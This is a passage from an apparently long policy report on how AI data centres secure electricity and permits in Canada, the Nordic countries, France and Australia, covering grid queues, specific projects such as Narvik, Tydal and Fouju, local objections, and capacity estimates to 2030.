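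The 500 MW pledge exceeds the 300 MW or so that Canada has now, but it is only 2.5% of the 20 GW planned. If companies built only 2 GW, the pledge would equal a quarter of that, and Canadian users and American tenants could then be competing for the same sites. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, thinks 500 MW may be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

Canada is therefore trying to attract foreign data centres while reserving a limited amount of capacity for its own companies through the sovereign compute pledge. According to the investor presentation, more investors were "seeking alternative destinations", which comes close to advertising for data centres the United States cannot house. The two aims are compatible as long as supply grows. Rent from a large American tenant could even finance a campus where Canadian companies used a smaller part. But if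 power stays scarce, provincial ministers will have to choose between foreign and Canadian companies, and Ontario has already said which owners it prefers.

### Local and Indigenous objections

Residents mostly object to noise, air and water pollution, and higher electricity bills. Mississauga and Oakville, two large suburbs of Toronto, have passed temporary moratoriums, according to Barrie 360's *Ontario to charge data centres higher electricity rates* (2026). Oakville used an interim control by-law, which Wildeboer Dellelce's *Legal Updates August 24, 2026* (2026) dates to 11 August. Under Ontario's planning law, such a by-law can last up to two years, long enough to make a developer go elsewhere.

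Ontario says data centres will pay the full cost of their power and make "substantial investments" in the places that host them. Premier Doug Ford has mentioned community centres, parks and roads. Data centres would also have to limit their environmental effects, for example by using closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. The province offers help with permits but no cash. The plan addresses complaints about electricity bills quite well if the surcharges are high enough, but it does much less for people who live next to the noise of cooling fans.

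Critics doubt that companies will keep their promises. In The Pointer's *‘Huge gaps’ in Doug Ford’s data centre plan, advocates say* (2026), one critic points out that a company could win approval by promising closed-loop cooling and then not build it, because the draft playbook had no penalties. Another says the playbook lacked details on water, renewable energy and reporting. The government could fix the first problem by writing each promise into the connection approval and fining companies that break it.

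Ontario has no plan to give municipalities a veto. However, they still control land use and development approvals, according to *Ontario's Data Centre Playbook*, a guide from AMCTO, an association of municipal officials. A developer therefore needs both the minister's permission to connect to the grid and the municipality's permission to build, and a dispute with the municipality may delay a project by a year or more.

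Indigenous objections can be a more serious legal risk. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could harm their rights. In January 2025 the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote to Alberta's premier to oppose Wonder Valley, saying nobody had properly consulted it about a project that would use land and river water in its traditional territory. The duty to consult doesn't usually give Indigenous peoples a veto, but a court can overturn a permit if the consultation was inadequate. Some First Nations own stakes in energy projects, which gives them income and more say in the design. A developer in a hurry should approach the affected nations before it chooses a site, because the duty still applies if it builds its own gas plant to avoid the grid queue.

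### What Canada could offer a 1 GW tenant

The table gives rough upper estimates for a single new tenant, assuming the tenant applies soon and the current rules stay in place. The estimate for Quebec also assumes that the sevenfold growth Hydro-Québec expects by 2035 occurs at a constant percentage rate from 2025.

| Province | By 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | A share of about 120 MW of growth | A share of about 240 MW of growth, or more under a special contract |
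| British Columbia | 300 MW, if it wins a whole round | 600 MW, if it wins two whole rounds |
| Ontario | A first phase of perhaps 100 to 200 MW | Up to 1 GW, if the minister gives it priority |
| Alberta | About 900 MW, if it takes over Greenlight's grid allocation | 1 GW or more, with its own gas plant |

A gigawatt in one place by 2028 is unlikely. The Carnegie model gives two to three years from approval to first chips for most countries, so even a 100 MW project approved today might not open until 2029. Greenlight comes closest because it already has a grid allocation, but a tenant would have to agree terms with its developers, and the site would still need time to reach full power. A developer could more plausibly get a few hundred megawatts by 2028, spread over several provinces. That would be useful for inference and could free part of an American campus for training.

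A gigawatt looks feasible in Alberta by 2030 if the tenant orders turbines soon and secures a gas supply. Saskatchewan is another possibility if Bell builds its site on schedule and rents most of it to one customer. Ontario could also supply a gigawatt, which is 4% of the province's peak demand, but the minister would have to give one company a tenth of all the power that data centres have requested. The province wants to attract more than five large data centres, so it may prefer to divide that power among several. Although people who suggest Canada as a host often mention Quebec's dams first, Quebec is the least likely of the four provinces to have a gigawatt ready by then.

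## How data centres get power in the Nordic countries

Canadian provinces increasingly choose data centres by what they would bring to the province. In Norway, by contrast, the grid operator, Statnett, must connect customers, and it has so far decided who can reserve scarce capacity based on how ready each project is to build. Many developers apply in the far north because electricity is cheapest there, and the grid has run out of capacity for them.

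### Why electricity is cheap in the north

Norway has five price zones, Sweden has four and Finland is a single zone. A daily auction sets each zone's price, accounting for how much power the lines between zones can carry. Suppose northern dams and wind farms can cheaply supply 4 GW, northern customers need 2.5 GW and the lines south can carry 1 GW. The remaining 0.5 GW has no buyer, so the northern price falls until some producers hold back their water. Southern customers meanwhile pay for power from more expensive plants. When the lines have spare capacity, the two prices converge.

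Norway's northern zone, NO4, generates about 28 TWh in a normal year and uses about 20 TWh, according to Statnett's *Svar på brev* (2026). Northern Sweden also has a surplus, which goes to southern Sweden and to other countries. A data centre can use these surpluses more easily than most customers can, because it needs little besides power, cooling and fibre. At first it mostly buys electricity that producers would otherwise sell very cheaply, so it barely affects other customers' prices.

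Statnett has reserved capacity for 1,150 MW of new demand north of the Svartisen glacier and nearly 1,000 MW in Helgeland, the district to its south. If customers built all of it, they would use about 16 TWh a year and turn the 8 TWh surplus in NO4, northern Norway's price area, into an 8 TWh deficit. In Statnett's simulations, average prices in northern Norway are then considerably higher than in Sweden or the rest of Norway. Statnett expects rising prices to deter some projects before that point.

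Near Narvik, a port in the northern half of NO4, power now flows south from the Ofoten substation about 80% of the time. Statnett expects it to flow north 80% of the time in 2030, mainly because of demand from two customers, the Melkøya gas plant and a data centre in Narvik.

Statnett is also studying whether to split NO4 in two. Because the whole zone has one price, the auction can't raise prices only in the far north when power is short there. It might even make customers in Rana and Mosjøen, two industrial towns further south, cut their use when the lines can't carry the saved power north. A split would fix this but would probably make electricity in Narvik more expensive on cold, windless days.

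### An application to Statnett

A developer applies to its local grid company, which passes the request on. Statnett itself assesses projects of 100 MW or more, and in July 2026 it introduced stricter tests, which it describes in Statnett's *Modenhetskrav for forbrukstilknytninger ≥ 100 MW* (2026). A developer must now provide:

- detailed site drawings and a breakdown of how much power each part of the site will draw;
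- a purchase contract, lease or option for land that the municipality has already zoned for the purpose;
- proof of funding for the current phase of work and a plan for funding the rest;
- a timetable for reaching full power, normally within six years.

The zoning rule is the biggest change, according to Statnett's *Strengere modenhetskrav og oppfølging for forbrukstilknytninger større eller lik 100 MW* (2026). A municipality must have done more than mark an area for industry in its general plan or start rezoning it. Statnett was already strict about land. RME, the Norwegian energy regulator, describes a 2025 case in which Statnett refused a customer that had no agreement with the landowners.

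If a project passes, Statnett checks whether the grid can safely supply it and reserves the capacity if it can. Otherwise, the project joins a queue while Statnett studies possible grid upgrades, and the developer may have to pay for part of them.

Developers can lose their reservations and their places in the queue. A delay of more than a year in something the developer controls, such as financing, starts a cancellation process, as does a delay of more than two years in permits. The developer can appeal to RME.

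Statnett tightened the tests because it had reserved 7,821 MW nationwide by early 2026, almost a third of Norway's record demand, and some of the companies holding that capacity were slow to use it. Statnett considers hydrogen and ammonia projects in the north particularly unlikely to go ahead. Cancelling these projects would free capacity for others, but perhaps not soon, because projects already in the queue have until July 2028 to get their land zoned.

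Statnett's *Oppsummering av høringsinnspill* (2026) reports that most companies that responded to the proposal supported stricter tests in principle. But the industry association Norsk Datasenterindustri (2026) pointed out that investors want a reserved connection and a date before they commit, while Statnett wants evidence of commitment before it reserves anything. The developer STACK EMEA (2026) worried that a slow grid connection could use up its six years, and gave the example of its planned data centre at Hønefoss, which has had reserved power since 2024.

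The final rules deal with STACK's problem fairly well. Statnett doesn't count delays that grid companies cause, and time in the queue extends the six-year deadline. The rules only partly solve the circular problem. A developer doesn't have to prove it can fund the whole project until its final investment decision, but it must persuade a municipality to zone land for a data centre that might never get power. That seems a reasonable way to deter speculators, though it favours companies that can wait.

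Even a project that is ready may get no grid capacity in the far north while new reservations north of Svartisen are paused, though customers with existing reservations will keep them. Statnett, the grid operator, says in its *Svarbrev* (2026) that it will review the situation every year, but that grid upgrades alone won't make room for everyone and queues will be "the new normal". A device to control flows on the line to Finland would have helped, but it is now expected in 2032.

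Statnett expects to make wide use of agreements that let it cut customers off when the grid is under strain. But at the highest level of new demand it modelled in the north, more than 1,400 MW above today's, some customers would be cut off for 7 to 8% of an average winter, and for the whole winter in a dry year. A data centre operator might accept a few days without power but would be unlikely to accept a whole season.

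Politicians are now looking for ways to manage the queue. Norway's parliament has considered a fee on capacity that customers reserve but don't use, and the government has proposed that grid companies refund some costs to developers whose projects are harmed by "priority decisions". The proposal suggests that ministers want to be able to move some projects ahead of others, which would bring Norway closer to the Canadian approach. Denmark ended first come, first served for data centres in February 2026, according to Moalem Weitemeyer's *First Come, First Served Is Abolished* (2026).

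### Sweden, Finland and Iceland

In Sweden, a developer usually applies to a regional grid company, which asks the national operator, Svenska kraftnät, for any extra capacity it needs. Sweden differs more from Norway in how it taxes electricity. Norway introduced a reduced rate for large data centres in 2016, whereas Sweden abolished its own in July 2023. A Swedish data centre now pays the full rate of roughly 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on location. That is about half the American electricity price in the Carnegie model, so the tax would reduce the value of a 100 MW site by around $200 million, as much as a delay of four or five months would.

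Finland's government also decided in 2025 to move data centres out of the low electricity tax class they shared with industry, raising their rate from 0.05 euro cents per kilowatt-hour to the general rate of about 2.2 cents. By the same reasoning, the increase amounts to about three months for a 100 MW site. Finland is a single price zone, so wholesale power is no cheaper in the north, and developers can choose a site for its grid connection and fibre.

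Iceland has no comparable queue of gigawatt projects, mainly because it has little power to offer. A developer there negotiates a supply contract, usually with the state power company Landsvirkjun, and competes with aluminium smelters that already use most of the country's electricity. A 1 GW cluster would need almost half as much electricity as Iceland generates. The country is better suited to sites of a few tens of megawatts.

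Municipalities control land use in Sweden and Finland as they do in Norway, so a developer needs local support as well as power. Large sets of backup generators also need an environmental permit.

Sweden's largest announced AI project is planned for Strängnäs, west of Stockholm, rather than the north, where electricity is cheaper. In June 2025 the Canadian investment company Brookfield said it would build a 750 MW data centre there as part of an investment of up to 95 billion kronor. It described this as a 10 to 15-year programme, so much of it would come after 2030. Finnish projects include a site at Mäntsälä, which the AI cloud company Nebius said in 2024 it would expand to 75 MW, and several Microsoft data centres near Helsinki whose waste heat is meant to warm homes. All of these would be useful for inference, but none is close to the size of the largest American sites.

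### Narvik

The best-known Nordic project shows how much can change between an announcement and a building. In July 2025 OpenAI, the computing company Nscale and the Norwegian investment firm Aker announced Stargate Norway, a 230 MW data centre near Narvik that would later grow to 520 MW. They chose the area for its hydropower and low local demand, as EnergyTech's *230-MW Stargate Norway AI Project Unites OpenAI, NVIDIA and Hydropower* describes. The first 100,000 Nvidia chips were due by the end of 2026, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*

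By September 2026 the contractor Hent had signed contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 MW (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). Work has begun and should finish in 2027.

| | Plan in July 2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 230 MW, later 520 MW | 230 MW of grid capacity, with building contracts for 100 MW |
| Chips | 100,000 by the end of 2026 | More than 30,000 due in 2027, in addition to an earlier order |
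| Main customer | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Project company | Nscale and Aker, in equal shares | Nscale |

Microsoft now rents the capacity. OpenAI had intended to take about half of the site but never reached an agreement with Nscale. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI may still use the site. It told CNBC that it would rent computing there through Microsoft, which was cheaper under the companies' existing contract, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

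Some Norwegian articles from September, including Fenstad's and Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026), still call OpenAI the customer, probably because they rely on the original announcement. Nscale (2026) names Microsoft as its customer, as does The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026), also from September.

An Nscale spokesperson told National Technology News that the company and Microsoft had deliberately postponed completion to install the newer chips (*Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*). This is plausible, since better chips can justify some delay, but they can't be the only reason for missing the original target. Hent had earlier been hired for only one 25 MW building, and the other two were still under contract negotiation or in early construction a few months before 100,000 chips were supposed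 to be running.

It is also unclear when the rest of the 230 MW will follow. In May, Nscale (2026) announced $790 million of committed loans for the site, plus an option to borrow the same amount for another 115 MW. The lenders have not committed to the second sum. Since 115 MW is half of the total, Nscale may so far have firm loans for only the first half.

The later expansion is even less certain. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the site could grow to 290 MW, but Hamar describes 290 MW as the size of a second stage, which fits the original total of 520 MW. The second stage has no reserved power, and the pause north of Svartisen stops Nscale from reserving any. The pause also affects the company's request for 140 MW at Ballangsleira, elsewhere in the municipality. Nscale's Scandinavian head, Stian Jenssen, has said that one of the company's projects in Portugal could have gone to Narvik if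 the power had been available.

Narvik has had a permitting problem too. Norwegian law requires anyone building a data centre above 2 MW to get approval for an analysis of possible uses for its waste heat before construction starts. The energy directorate, NVE, found that Nscale had begun without one and threatened a fine if it didn't deliver the analysis by 15 November. The problem is minor compared with the grid, but an earlier analysis could have made a real difference locally, because it is much cheaper to plan for heating nearby buildings or greenhouses before the pipes are laid.

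### Hemnes, Tydal and West Virginia

Nscale's largest Norwegian proposal is a campus of up to 1 GW at Hemnes in Helgeland. Hemnes is south of Svartisen, so the pause doesn't apply, but the queue is full. Nscale can get the power only if other projects drop out, according to Valle's *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (2026). The company hopes to start building the first 250 MW in 2027.

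Statnett estimates that a new line to Sweden, from Helgeland to Grundfors, would allow about 700 MW of extra demand, which is less than Nscale alone wants. Building it would require an agreement with the Swedish authorities and could take a long time. Customers in Helgeland have already reserved about 1,000 MW, and even if they build only part of what they have reserved, they would use up the district's surplus.

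Data-centre companies often ask for far more power than they expect to get. In Norway, Viseth lists requests from Nscale for 1,800 MW, from Google for 1,440 MW on top of what it already has, and from the Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure for 1,120 MW. Meeting all three would add more than a sixth to the country's record demand.

A much smaller site at Tydal, in central Norway, has advanced further by reusing an existing grid connection. The data centre there mined bitcoin for several years and has 180 MW of power. Its owner, Singapore-based Bitdeer, has removed the mining machines and is converting the site to AI. The first phase should open at the end of 2026 and the second in early 2027, according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026).

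Bitdeer has signed a 16-year contract worth NOK 55 billion (about $5.9 billion) with Volta Infrastructure, a company that builds and runs AI data centres. Volta's customer is a leading American AI laboratory that neither company will name. The laboratory will get 121 MW of computing, which needs 133 MW in total, and Bitdeer will keep the other 47 MW for its own AI business. An eight-year extension would raise the contract's value to almost NOK 76 billion.

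The price works out at about $230 a month for each kilowatt of total power. That is slightly above McKinsey's range of $150 to $200 for landlords, so Bitdeer seems to be acting mainly as a landlord, while Dell supplies the equipment. The contract suggests that an American AI company will pay well for Norwegian power that is available soon, even in a region that generates less electricity than it uses. It is weak evidence of overflow from the United States, however, because the laboratory plans to serve European customers from Tydal and may have wanted this computing in Europe anyway.

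Nscale's biggest project is in West Virginia rather than Norway. In March 2026 the company announced that it was acquiring Monarch, a campus with room for more than 8 GW of on-site power (Nscale, 2026). The site will run on gas and start operating in late 2027, according to *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026). The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* gives the first half of 2028 as the date for the initial 2 GW, so a small part may open before the rest.

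Anthropic agreed in August to pay Nscale $45 billion for computing. Fenstad says Nscale will supply it from the Monarch campus over six years. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 GW there, but Microsoft and Google both turned down the capacity that Anthropic later took, according to The Next Web.

Nscale announced its Narvik project first, but if both projects keep to their schedules, it will have about 100 MW there in 2027 and twenty times as much in West Virginia a year later. The West Virginia project, Monarch, could easily be late, given that large turbines are hard to get and Narvik has slipped so far. Still, Nscale has access to both countries and has put its largest site where it can burn gas without waiting for the grid. A Nordic host that can't offer this has to compete on how soon it can connect data centres to the grid.

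A developer that misses that date can lose its tenant. In October Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre because a lack of electricity would badly delay the project, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026). Narvik is in a stronger position because it already has its first 230 MW of grid capacity.

### The dispute over who should get the power

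Norwegian municipalities generally want as many jobs per megawatt as possible, but data centres provide few. Tydal has about 50 employees and expects 100 jobs once the new data centre is running, including specialists who work for its customers. That is a little over one job for every two megawatts. At the same ratio, a 1 GW campus at Hemnes would provide about 560 jobs and use electricity equal to roughly 5% of Norway's 2025 consumption.

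In a municipality as small as Tydal, 100 jobs can still matter a great deal. The data centre's chairman, Haakon Bryhni, says the whole community will benefit, and the company is building 15 houses there. Construction also brings temporary work. In Narvik, a joint venture between Nscale and the regional energy company Nordkraft will manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

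Towns also have a reason to accept a data centre even if they would rather have a factory. A politician in Hamar told Viseth they had voted for a TikTok data centre because the company could otherwise have gone to nearby Raufoss, and the local grid would have been just as full. Jenssen makes the same argument about countries, warning that if Norway doesn't use the capacity in Helgeland, Sweden may get the investment. This reasoning makes sense for each town but can be bad for the country, because every town may accept a project that none of them would have chosen. A national system for ranking projects could avoid that, but ministers would have to make a difficult choice between industries.

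Household bills are a more serious worry in the north, where people are used to cheap power. By Viseth's figures, an average Norwegian household uses about 15,700 kilowatt-hours a year. If the northern price rose from its 2025 average of 10 øre to 55 øre, the lowest average in the south, it would pay about NOK 7,000 (roughly $750) more a year before any state support. Data centres would be only one cause, since Melkøya and other industry are also using up the surplus.

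AI companies can afford such a price increase much better than an aluminium smelter, because electricity is a small part of their costs. Statnett warns that new customers with a high willingness to pay could displace existing ones. High prices alone would therefore do little to hold back AI, and the factories that municipalities most want to keep might leave first.

Other users are already losing out on grid capacity. Moja Norwegia's *What's Next for Electricity in Norway?* reports that Norwegian grid companies have turned down businesses in several regions and that the shortage has even affected the submarine base at Ramsund in the north. Fish processors, shops and other small users are growing too, and Statnett now sets aside more capacity for them. Politicians find it hard to tell a fish farm that it can't expand because a foreign company reserved the power first, which is one reason a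 fee on unused reservations appeals to them.

New power plants would ease almost all of these conflicts, but many of the same people oppose them. Statnett considers more generation in the north essential, and much of it would have to be wind power. Opposition to data centres is still mostly local, and Viseth compares it to the resistance to wind farms. Opponents of wind power fear that data centres will create demand for more turbines, and foreign ownership is a common complaint about both. The left-wing party Rødt has already taken up the issue, though most local politicians and the government remain fairly welcoming. Developers could improve their case by paying for new generation, but that would help them least where residents object to the turbines more than to the data centre.

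### Whether a Nordic site can reach frontier scale before 2030

A Nordic site is very unlikely to be large enough for frontier training before 2030. Even if Nscale finished all of Hemnes by then, the site would have about 1 GW, while Epoch AI projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW.

Hemnes probably won't be finished by 2030. The company has no reservation for the full gigawatt, and many of the weaker projects ahead of it can keep their places in the queue until mid-2028 while they try to get land zoned. A developer that received power then would have about 18 months to build before 2030. A first phase of 250 MW is possible if enough capacity becomes free sooner. Narvik could reach 230 MW, and Strängnäs may have a few hundred megawatts by the end of the decade if Brookfield builds quickly.

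Northern Sweden is the most likely exception. Statnett expects part of the region to keep an electricity surplus even as demand grows, and a cancelled steel or hydrogen plant could free a large grid connection at short notice. A developer would have to pay the higher Swedish tax, but that costs less than a six-month delay. The developer would still need a site with zoned land and several hundred megawatts of grid capacity available in the next year or so.

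The Nordic countries can offer American companies several sites of 100 to 250 MW much sooner than a single one-gigawatt site. Developers could use the smaller sites for inference and smaller experiments, and link a few of them overland for a modest training run. The first sites ready will probably be ones like Tydal, where an existing customer gives up power that the grid already delivers.

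## France's nuclear surplus and Australia's solar and wind potential

A developer that wants more than a few hundred megawatts in one place has better prospects in France than in the Nordic countries. France's net electricity exports were roughly 90 TWh in both 2024 and 2025, enough for about ten 1 GW clusters, and most of its power comes from reactors that run day and night. Australia, by contrast, has strong sun, good wind and plenty of land, but much of its firm power comes from old coal plants, so a developer would have to build most of the supply for a large cluster.

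### How the French state prepares sites

An ordinary data centre in the most congested parts of the Paris region can wait up to nine years for a grid connection, which is longer than it takes to get permits and build the site (Loupia, 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center*). The head of Iliad, a French telecoms group with a cloud business, also complains that authorising an AI data centre in France takes two and a half years (Lellouche, 2026, *Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France*).

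The French government does much of the slow work before a developer arrives. Officials look for sites with enough land, grid capacity and local support, then offer them to data centre developers. By January 2026 they had identified 63 such sites, and developers had secured 26 of them, according to the Ministère chargé de l’Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). A state task force that includes the grid operator, RTE, was helping 52 companies through the process.

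Some of the best sites belong to EDF, the state-owned electricity company. A closed power station leaves behind industrial land and a high-capacity grid connection, which a data centre can use to draw power instead of supplying it. In 2025 EDF offered four sites totalling about 2 GW and said they would save developers several years. Data Center Dynamics' *EDF calls for expressions of interest from data center developers* describes how EDF opened bidding for its site at Montereau, south-east of Paris, in April 2025. EDF expects the first part of the data centre there to open in 2027, which is about as fast as a typical American project.

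RTE, France's grid operator, has a "fast track" for the largest sites. When many companies ask for power, a grid operator normally has to choose between building lines for all of them, which wastes money on projects that never happen, and waiting to see which are real, in which case the grid may fill up before the new lines are ready. RTE (2025) decided to give priority to lines in areas where companies confirm their commitment to a site. For fast-track sites, the state has already chosen the location, so RTE can plan one large connection instead of studying dozens of speculative requests.

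In January France had five fast-track sites, and the ministry said each could get more than 700 MW within three to four years (by about 2029 or 2030). Three had a developer, and the state was awarding the other two. The table combines these with the EDF sites that have a known size or developer.

| Site | Developer | Power | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju, near Paris (fast track) | Campus IA | 240 MW, then 700 MW, eventually 1.4 GW | First buildings in early 2028 |
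| Montereau (fast track, EDF land) | EDF and OpCore | More than 700 MW possible | First part in 2027 |
| Escaudain, Le Bosquel and Dunkirk, in the north (fast track) | One or more still to be settled in January 2026 | More than 700 MW possible at each | Grid capacity by about 2029 or 2030 |
| Bouchain, in the north (EDF land) | SoftBank, as preferred bidder | 400 MW | Not announced |

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, would build at Bouchain on the site of a former power station, under a long lease, according to EDF. EDF chose another company, Eclairion, for a second former power station (BeBeez, *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects*, 2026). In July EDF invited bids for a former industrial site at Creys-Mépieu, near Lyon, so the supply of prepared land is still growing.

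The five fast-track sites could together supply at least 3.5 GW by about 2030. No Canadian province or Nordic country has offered AI companies that much grid power on a comparable timetable. But the power would have to be split among several sites, because only Fouju has a published plan to exceed a gigawatt.

### The campus at Fouju

A €50 billion data centre campus is planned for Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. The plan grew out of an AI partnership that France and the UAE announced in February 2025. The Emirati fund MGX is paying for the campus together with France's state investment bank, Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. The official report on the public consultation (CNDP, 2026) describes about a dozen data centres on 70 hectares, connected to two of RTE's 400-kilovolt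 lines.

The developers got their building permit for the first phase on 28 August 2026, 15 months after the government announced a giant data centre for the Paris region. That is half the time Iliad's chief complains about. Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, shows that they did this by running the procedures side by side. RTE consulted on the power lines from July 2025 to February 2026, and the public consultation on the campus and the hearings on rezoning the land took place during the same months. RTE signed the fast-track contract in January, before the project had any of its main permits. A single public inquiry in May then covered the environmental permits, the rezoning and the building permit.

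The local authority says construction will start in September 2026, though archaeologists expected to keep digging on 15 hectares until the end of the year. The first three data centres and their substation should open in early 2028. According to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), RTE is to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW by the end of 2029, through a connection that can eventually carry 1.4 GW.

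The campus's final size is less clear. The regional environmental authority put the total consumption of 11 planned buildings at around 850 MW, well below 1.4 GW. RTE may have allowed for later expansion, or the authority may have assumed that the site would rarely run at full power. If 850 MW is right, the finished campus would be smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2 is today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly think the gigawatt-scale plans in France and Australia will at best match what industry leaders built years earlier.

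Legal challenges are now the main threat to the schedule. Opponents had filed six by late October, according to Blot, in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*. In France, a challenge doesn't automatically stop construction, but a judge can suspend or annul a permit, and lenders may hesitate to pay for chips while that is possible. Residents worry about the 613 backup generators, which need regular testing, and about 680 cooling units. The mayor, who is more enthusiastic, expects millions of euros a year in tax for a village whose annual budget is €650,000. The backers promise 300 to 500 jobs, about as many per megawatt as at Tydal in Norway.

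### Mistral's own build

French AI computing is still small. Mistral's main site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel near Paris, has 44 MW, about a twenty-eighth of what Colossus 2 draws. NVIDIA says Mistral's first deployment, with 18,000 GB200 systems, is already running. According to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, seven banks then lent Mistral money for 13,800 newer GB300 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The chips were due to start running in the second quarter of 2026. A 10 MW inference site at Les Ulis was due to be fully operational by the third quarter (w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026)).

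Mistral wants 200 MW of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027 and 1 GW by 2030. It has secured 96 MW at Fouju and can expand there to 200 MW, but Fouju doesn't open until early 2028. Its two existing French sites total 54 MW, so it would need almost 150 MW elsewhere within about a year to meet its 2027 target. It is also building in Sweden, though a delay of some months looks likely.

The 2030 target depends on customers paying for computing that doesn't exist yet. Mistral has started to sell long-term commitments for future capacity, and five large companies and institutions have signed up, including the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, points out that ASML is also a major investor in Mistral, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company with no stake in Mistral.

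Microsoft's multi-billion-dollar deal with Mistral, agreed in July, is better evidence. It lets Microsoft use part of Mistral's European infrastructure, including thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. La Clé Publique reports that Microsoft will use them to develop AI as well as to serve its cloud customers. That makes the deal one of the closest things to overflow computing in Europe so far, although Microsoft may have wanted some of this capacity in Europe anyway.

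Nebius, a foreign AI cloud company that is also expanding in Finland, plans to open a data centre at Béthune, in northern France, at the end of 2026 and to spend a total of €8 billion on it (Mestayer, 2026, *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center*).

### How long the French surplus will last

Data-centre companies are reserving French power much faster than they are using it. Their projects' combined power rose from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and almost 21 GW in October 2026. The figures come from the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, as reported in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). In January, the ministry counted only 5.8 GW with both a site and a commitment to connect, out of 28.6 GW that companies were seeking, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a secured project.

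If companies built all 21 GW and used 70% of it on average, as the Norwegian regulator NVE assumes for data centres, they would consume about 129 TWh a year, far more than France exports. But many of the projects are doubtful. Loupia reports that the Paris region's planning agency blames "phantom" projects for some of the congestion in RTE's queue. Europe 2031 estimates, based on announced projects, that France will have 37% of Europe's AI computing in 2031, or nearly 8 GW. At full load, that would use around 68 TWh a year, most of France's present surplus.

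The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) calls relying on the surplus a very risky bet. In its high forecast, data centres use 80 TWh in 2035, twice as much as all French transport, and the surplus could disappear by then. The think tank also notes that French electricity exports earn money and replace fossil-fuel power in neighbouring countries. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) adds that data centres' reservations already compete with factories that want to switch from fossil fuels to electricity.

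These are good reasons for France to be careful about decades-long contracts, but weaker reasons for a developer to avoid a site that opens in 2028. The Shift Project itself thinks serious competition for electricity is unlikely before 2035 unless renewable power grows more slowly than planned. A greater short-term danger would be a repeat of the 2022 reactor problems, when France became a net importer of electricity for the year. As in a Norwegian drought, the likely result would be higher prices rather than blackouts.

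A French site also has few alternatives if RTE, the grid operator, connects it late. No data centre in France runs directly on gas, according to the Shift Project, whereas several in Ireland already had contracts for gas connections in 2025. An American developer used to starting on its own turbines would have to rely on RTE's connection dates.

### What Australia asks of data centres

Australia's federal government published its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* on 23 March 2026. They apply to new or expanded hyperscale data centres, large AI computing sites and co-location sites, where several customers rent space (Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for ‘national interest’ data centres*). The law firm Ashurst lists five expectations. Developers should put Australia's national interest first, support its energy transition, use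 water responsibly and invest in local skills. The fifth concerns research and local capability.

The Australian Government's *Australia’s expectations for data centres* describes what the country "requires" from companies, but HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* explains that the expectations are not legally binding. Companies have an incentive to meet them because the government will prioritise federal approvals for projects that do. A company that brings its own new wind and solar power should therefore get its federal permits sooner than one that only draws on the grid. It is hard to say how much sooner, and the states control most planning decisions, which federal priority can do little to speed up.

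This is a milder system than Ontario's, where a minister would be able to decide whether a large data centre gets connected at all. It suits a country that wants the investment. Pinsent Masons cites a forecast from Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation of A$85 billion to A$135 billion in data centre investment within a decade.

### Coal plants, connections and projects

Australia's eastern and southern states share one grid, while Western Australia and the Northern Territory have their own. Coal still supplies about half of the electricity on the shared grid, but the plants break down more often as they age. In its 2024 plan, the market operator expected about 90% of this coal capacity to close by 2035. Origin Energy has already postponed the closure of Eraring, a 2.9 GW plant north of Sydney and the country's largest, from 2027 to 2029. Queensland's government also wants to run its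 state-owned coal plants for longer.

A 1 GW cluster would add to demand just as coal plants close and their firm power is lost. If it delayed a plant's closure, other customers would pay to keep the plant running, and the developer would have trouble claiming to support the energy transition. Old coal sites do have the same kind of grid connection that EDF is offering in France, so whoever controls one could combine a data centre with batteries and lines to new wind farms. However, Australia has no national programme to prepare such sites in advance.

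Connection times differ by state. Queensland's average of a little over two years isn't a good guide to Sydney and Melbourne, where most Australian data centres are and new ones have to compete for the same substations. Tasmania has hydropower and a cool climate, but its grid is too small to handle a gigawatt of new demand.

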